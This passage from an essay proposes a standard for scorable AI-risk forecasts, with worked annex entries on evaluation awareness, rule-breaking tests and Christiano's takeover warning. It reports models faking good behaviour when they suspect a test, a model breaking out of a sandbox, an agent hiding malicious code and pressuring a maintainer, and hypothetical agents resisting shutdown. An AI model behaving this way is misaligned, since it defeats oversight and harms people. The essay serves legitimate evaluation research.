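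Before the November test, each side could have forecast two rates of bad behaviour, one for the ordinary scenarios and one for versions with no sign of a test. An optimist would have forecast low rates in both. A pessimist who expected the model to fake good behaviour would have forecast a much higher rate in the second.

### When the model suspects a test

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if the model thinks someone is checking. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of test cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

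Suppose an honest model breaks the rules in 3% of scenarios whether or not it suspects a test. A faking model breaks them in 3% of scenarios when it is suspicious and in 40% when it isn't. If both are suspicious 96% of the time, the faker's overall rate is

0.96 × 3% + 0.04 × 40% = 4.5%,

which is hard to distinguish from 3%. In 100 scenarios, almost all the useful evidence comes from the four in which the model wasn't suspicious. If it behaves well in all four, the likelihood ratio is (0.97/0.6)⁴, or about 7 to 1 in favour of honesty. Only ten unsuspicious scenarios with good behaviour would give a ratio of more than 100 to 1.

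A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

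Claude Opus 5.5 scored 36% on this measure of test awareness but broke out of the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. This slightly favours the optimists because it suggests that test awareness doesn't explain the whole difference between models, although Anthropic measured awareness and sandbox behaviour in different scenarios.

Optimists cite test awareness too, when they excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. After the AISI incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important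 evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that readily persuades itself that nothing is real could do so outside a test.

AISI has also followed up its own expectations within months, which few writers on either side do. In May 2026 it described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A numerical forecast for each property would let outsiders check how much faster than expected it weakened.

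### A matched pair

A matched pair is two claims, one from each side, that give different probabilities for the same observable result. Here is an invented example.

> AISI will prepare 1,000 scenarios in which an AI agent could finish its task by using credentials or files that it has been told not to use. Each scenario will have two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like real work. By December 31, 2027, AISI will run both versions on the Claude model with the highest price per token among those on general sale on July 1, 2027. The result is Yes if the model breaks the rule in at least 30 of the realistic versions, and at least three times as often in those as in the obvious tests. Otherwise it is No. The pessimist claims, "There is a 60% chance of Yes, because training mostly teaches models to behave well when someone may be watching." The optimist claims, "There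 is a 10% chance of Yes, because training gives models aims that don't depend on who is watching." Both claims are void if the model shows suspicion that it is being tested, in its written reasoning or its internal state, in more than a quarter of the realistic versions, or if AISI has not published the results by March 31, 2028.

A Yes would favour the pessimist by 6 to 1, and a No would favour the optimist by 2.25 to 1. A reader who began undecided would move to 86% confidence in the pessimist's view after a Yes, or to 69% in the optimist's after a No. The minimum of 30 stops a difference such as three cases against one from counting as a Yes.

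Both versions of a scenario contain the same temptation, so the pessimist can't dismiss good behaviour by saying the tasks were too easy. A low rate of rule-breaking in the obvious tests wouldn't help the optimist, because both sides expect it. The result would concern only one model and one kind of rule-breaking, so it would bear on whether that model belongs above level 3 of Martin's scale, but much less on what a superintelligence would need.

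The pair of claims is most likely to fail by becoming void. If a model suspected it was being tested in 96% of even the realistic versions, neither claim would be scored, so each person should also forecast the chance that the pair becomes void.

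## A standard for scorable AI risk claims

The matched pair about Claude models takes about 200 words to express two short opinions, and a whole essay written that way would be hard to read. Writers can instead attach an annex with a dated list of the claims they are willing to have scored. Below is a proposed checklist for each entry, based on practices forecasters already use.

1. The claim in one sentence, worded so that it doesn't mislead a reader who skips the rest.
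2. A probability. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, as *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out.
3. A date, with a time zone, and whether the event has to begin or end by then.
4. Resolution criteria, with a source for the answer and a fallback in case the source disappears.
5. A named resolver other than the author, who has agreed to do the job.
6. The conditions assumed, such as no pause in AI development. If one fails, the claim is void for everyone.
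7. One or more precursors, each with its own date and probability.
8. A rival view's probability for the same event, ideally supplied by someone who holds that view.
9. What the author will conclude from either result, and from a near miss.

Forecasters rarely consider what probability a rival would give unless someone asks. Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over almost 20 years for his 2005 book, which Collins reviews in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The experts nearly always worked out the odds as if their own understanding of the world were correct.

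Asking people for a probability can be enough to get one. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the Mechanize essay who now works at Google DeepMind, whether AI systems would soon improve themselves explosively using a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil put the chance at perhaps 10% to 20% over the next three years, and Kokotajlo thought it was over 50%. If their figures are 15% and 55%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by almost 4 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by about 2 to 1. They would still have to define an explosion, since Erdil described it only as something like ten years of progress in six months.

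Writing down the conclusions in advance guards against learning more from success than from failure. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, another review of the book, reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59%. After a correct forecast, the figures were 80% and 60% respectively. If a miss should lower confidence in a theory from 70% to 40%, a typical hedgehog would stop at about 64% and a typical fox at about 52%.

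### The essay and its annex

In the essay, the writer can number each sentence that has an entry in the annex and say that everything else is argument or illustration. Graders then don't have to guess which of several hundred sentences were predictions. The writer should archive the annex on the day of publication and list any later changes. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once forecasting has opened. If it does make a change, it usually notes it on the question's page.

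The writer should also decide in advance how much each entry counts. The AI Futures Project's grade for *AI 2027* ranged from 58% to 84%, depending on how it combined the predictions.

Scenario writers should check that their probabilities add up. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up and had them split the question into many detailed possibilities. According to Collins, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' added up to 209%. A writer who lists five ways for AI to escape human control could easily make the same mistake, so it is safer to estimate the probability that AI escapes by any of them first, then divide that figure among the five.

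Several groups already follow parts of the checklist. The State of AI Report lists its predictions separately, and the AI Futures Project published forecasts of timelines and takeoff alongside its scenario, but both grade their own work. The superforecasters who worked on the conditional trees wrote down their conclusions in advance. US intelligence agencies have also taken up Sherman Kent's idea. In a class on forecasting for Edge (2015), Tetlock said that they had begun attaching numbers to their seven-point scale of probability words.

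### Blocking the excuses

LeCompte lists seven belief-system defences from Tetlock's book. The table matches each with the clause that blocks it. The wording for near misses, bad timing and right mistakes comes from a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2007), in which Tetlock described how experts explained their errors about the Iraq War. The other examples are invented.

| Defence | How it sounds | What blocks it |
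|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "That isn't what I meant" | The author wrote the resolution criteria, and someone else applies them |
| An unlikely shock intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the war" | Only the listed conditions can void the claim |
| The event nearly happened | "It almost went my way" | The author has defined a near miss and said what it would show |
| The forecast was right but early | "I'll be proved right later" | The date has passed, so a later date makes a new claim |
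| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these things" | The author gave a probability, and could have given a less confident one |
| It was the right mistake | "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances" | The probability states what the author believes, and the case for caution goes in the essay |
| It was bad luck | "The odds were on my side" | The author's and the rival's probabilities determine how much one miss counts |

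Near misses need a rule that applies to both sides. Collins reports that experts often asked for their own near misses to be excused, but almost none made the same allowance for other people. Refusing partial credit also seems to do little harm. When Tetlock tried giving it, the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only when the amounts were implausibly large.

These clauses prevent a writer from changing the score, but the writer can still revise the theory. Gershman (2019) argues that it can be rational to save a theory by adding an assumption, and that doing so can lead to a discovery, as it did with Neptune. A writer who thinks of a good explanation after a miss should leave the miss on the record and put the explanation in the next annex as a new, dated claim.

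### Rewriting Christiano's warning

Christiano began his Toronto lectures on November 9, 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His warning might look like this as an annex entry. The 50% and 33% are his figures, and the rest is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI systems will take control of the United States or China from its government. |
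| Probability | 50% |
| Date | The end of November 9, 2029 (UTC) |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if, for 30 days in a row ending by the date, AI systems control the country's armed forces, electricity grid or main communications networks against its government's orders, and attempts to shut them down fail. The source is public statements by that government or, if it can't make any, by at least three others. |
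| Resolver | Three people named before publication, one chosen by Christiano, one by Erdil and one by both. The claim is void if they can't reach a majority decision by February 9, 2030. |
| Conditions | Before the date or a takeover, no law, government order or agreement among companies stops OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from training more capable models for over 90 days. Otherwise the claim is void. |
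| Precursors | Under the same conditions, a 33% chance that by November 16, 2027 one AI system beats leading experts in at least 45 of 50 fields in blind tests run by METR. A 40% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI company confirms that its agents kept running for a week after it tried to stop them. |
| Rival's probability | 5% |
| Conclusions | The author gives a near miss (control of another country, or for under 30 days) a 10% chance, and the rival gives it 3%. A takeover favours the author by 10 to 1, a near miss favours the author by about 3 to 1, and neither favours the rival by 2.3 to 1. A near miss scores as No. |

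The probability depends on a condition that reporters have described in two ways. Wells reported it as AI development continuing as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) described it as AI companies failing to take proactive steps. A company could take many such steps, such as tightening security, without slowing down. The entry bases its condition on speed because it is easier to tell when training has stopped than whether a company has been careful enough.

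A 50% chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant. This is consistent with Christiano telling Patel a week later that the risk over the next year would be significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions.

Governments are most likely to halt training after an alarming incident, so the claim could become void just when Christiano's warning looked most accurate. The annex should therefore include a second entry without the condition. Christiano would have to supply its probability, because he has said only that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even if governments slow development.

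Limiting the claim to two countries makes it easier to satisfy than his definition, which covers the whole Earth, but also makes it more likely that someone elsewhere could report the result. That person might not be sure what had happened. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and make it unclear whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame. The claim therefore becomes void if the resolvers can't decide, because resolving it as No by default would reward the sceptic for the confusion.

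The first precursor tests Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, but someone could accept that estimate and still expect people to stay in control. The second concerns control. In *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano illustrates the danger with a Claude agent that posted malicious code, hid what it had done and used a fake user to pressure the software's maintainer. Agents that kept running after their developer had tried to stop them would be a more serious incident of this type.

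The main case the entry misses is a quiet takeover, in which AI systems run so much of the economy and government that nobody dares to give an order against them. Christiano would probably say those systems were calling the shots, but the claim would resolve No. The entry also leaves out why he thinks a takeover would be terrible, which belongs in the essay. He told his audience that many people would probably die and that, even if they didn't, humans would no longer determine their own future.

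Erdil would need to replace the invented 5% with his own figure. He gives explosive self-improvement at most a 20% chance over three years. He presumably thinks a takeover is less likely than that, but he could expect a takeover to happen by another route.

### Rewriting Mechanize's claim about iteration

Barnett and colleagues write that "AIs can be made safer through continuous iteration and adjustment". The word "can" makes this claim almost impossible to disprove, because any failure could be blamed on developers not trying hard enough. "Safer" is also too easy to satisfy. An AI system could become safer with every version and still be too dangerous once it was powerful enough to resist control.

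The claim is part of their reply to the argument that developers will get only one try, so the entry below is about whether fixes still work once an AI system can resist control in some circumstances. All figures in the entry are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least four of five dangerous behaviours that Anthropic reduced in 2026 will still be rare in a Claude model that is powerful enough to resist control. |
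| Probability | 92% |
| Date | The end of December 31, 2028 (UTC) |
| Resolution criteria | By June 30, 2027, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) will choose five behaviours that Anthropic reported in 2026 and said it had reduced. By the date, it will test Anthropic's most expensive publicly available model in 1,000 realistic scenarios for each. A behaviour is rare if it appears in no more than 5% of them. |
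| Resolver | AISI, or METR if AISI can't run the tests. The claim is void if neither has published results by March 31, 2029. |
| Conditions | In a staged exercise in which AISI instructs it to try, the model keeps a copy of itself running for a week against a professional security team. It suspects a test in no more than a quarter of the scenarios. Otherwise the claim is void. |
| Precursor | A 10% chance that the matched pair about Claude's rule-breaking resolves Yes by the end of 2027. |
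| Rival's probability | 34% |
| Conclusions | Four or five rare behaviours favour the author by 2.7 to 1. Three is a near miss, but favours the rival by almost 5 to 1. Two or fewer favour the rival by 37 to 1. |

In the earlier example, an optimist gave each fix a 90% chance of lasting and a pessimist gave it 60%. If the five fixes are independent, the chance that at least four last is 92% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist. If only three last, the optimist should become less confident, even though the forecast missed by just one fix, because that result is much more likely on the pessimist's figures.

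The staged exercise is there because the two sides probably agree about weaker models. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better grading and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. If AISI tested an ordinary model in 2027, Christiano and Barnett might both expect the fixes to last. The exercise measures whether the model could resist control when told to, while the other scenarios measure how it behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave.

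If a behaviour returns in one version and Anthropic fixes it again before the test, it still counts as rare. That seems a fair way to test a theory about continuous adjustment, but the claim could therefore resolve Yes after an alarming year in which Anthropic had to fix the same fault three times.

More of the original meaning is lost here than in Christiano's case. Barnett and his colleagues expect iteration to deal with problems nobody has seen yet, while AISI would test for five known ones. If a sixth problem caused a disaster in 2028, the entry could still resolve Yes. A second entry could give the chance that Anthropic will reduce every serious new fault it reports in 2027 by 90% within six months. Neither entry would show whether iteration will keep working until superintelligence, which is what the essay's readers most want to know.

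### Objections

The rewritten claims illustrate the objection that measurable questions crowd out important ones. Metaculus suggests replacing "Will the US decline as a world power?" with questions about the country's economic rank, the dollar's place as the leading reserve currency and the size of the public debt. All of these could resolve No while America's alliances collapsed. The best remedy is to list the essay's most important claims that have no entry in the annex and explain why they have none. Someone who reads only the scores will still miss those claims, so the annex should never appear without the list.

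Strict wording can also produce a result that nobody intended. Parallel Forecast describes a question about whether an incident in the disputed South China Sea would cause loss of life. A battleship that accidentally ran over a fishing boat would satisfy it. The resolver should apply the wording, but can add a note saying that the result doesn't fit the question's stated purpose. If one such accident turns a 90% forecast from right to wrong, it raises the writer's average Brier score over 20 entries by 0.04, so the resolver should publish the average both with and without the entries that have a note.

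A third complaint is that the standard punishes careful writers, because someone who says 70% can be publicly wrong, while someone who warns of "serious risk" can claim to have been right whatever happens. The way experts gain attention makes this worse. LeCompte reports that the more overconfident experts in Tetlock's study tended to be more prominent in the media, and that the public judges forecasts by cues such as fame and the amount of detail.

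Graders can correct some of this by treating every prediction without a number as 50%, which always scores 0.25. A well-calibrated writer can expect to score 0.21 on a 70% forecast and 0.09 on a 90% forecast, so giving numbers improves their score on average (lower is better). But an overconfident writer who says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time can expect to score 0.33, which is worse than giving no number. Interviewers can also help by asking for numbers. Christiano had spoken of "a pretty severe risk" over the next 6 to 12 months, and he gave a number when Patel asked where he would place it.

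The economist John Cochrane defended arguments that don't lead to predictions. He thought that trying to capture everything about a complicated economy produces a muddle, so people need explanations of principle and of what tends to happen when all else is equal (Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011)). He also thought hedgehogs' real strength was conditional forecasting. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock restated this as something Tetlock's exercises had failed to capture, and welcomed the chance to address it.

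Cochrane is right that an explanation can be valuable without a forecast. A reader can check whether the steps of an argument follow without waiting until 2029. An essay that only explains how an AI system might come to resist shutdown needs no annex, but it needs one if its writer also says that this will probably happen. Cochrane's conditional forecasts could go in an annex too, provided somebody can check their conditions. "All else equal" is not a usable condition because, as *Forecasting tournaments* notes, all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

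Finally, a few resolved questions can't show whose view of the world is best. Ana needed about 340 to show that she was a better forecaster than Ben. Some hedgehogs told Tetlock that even his study was too short, because the long-term trends they believed in would eventually prevail. Collins points out that only a few of them could be right, because they believed in such different trends.

Entries on which two writers strongly disagree provide evidence much faster. Suppose one writer gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance and the other gives each 20%. If six happen, the result favours the first writer's forecasts by about 46 to 1, and if two happen, it favours the second's by about 28 to 1. But if all ten depend on how fast AI improves, we could fairly conclude at most that one writer had a better idea of the pace.
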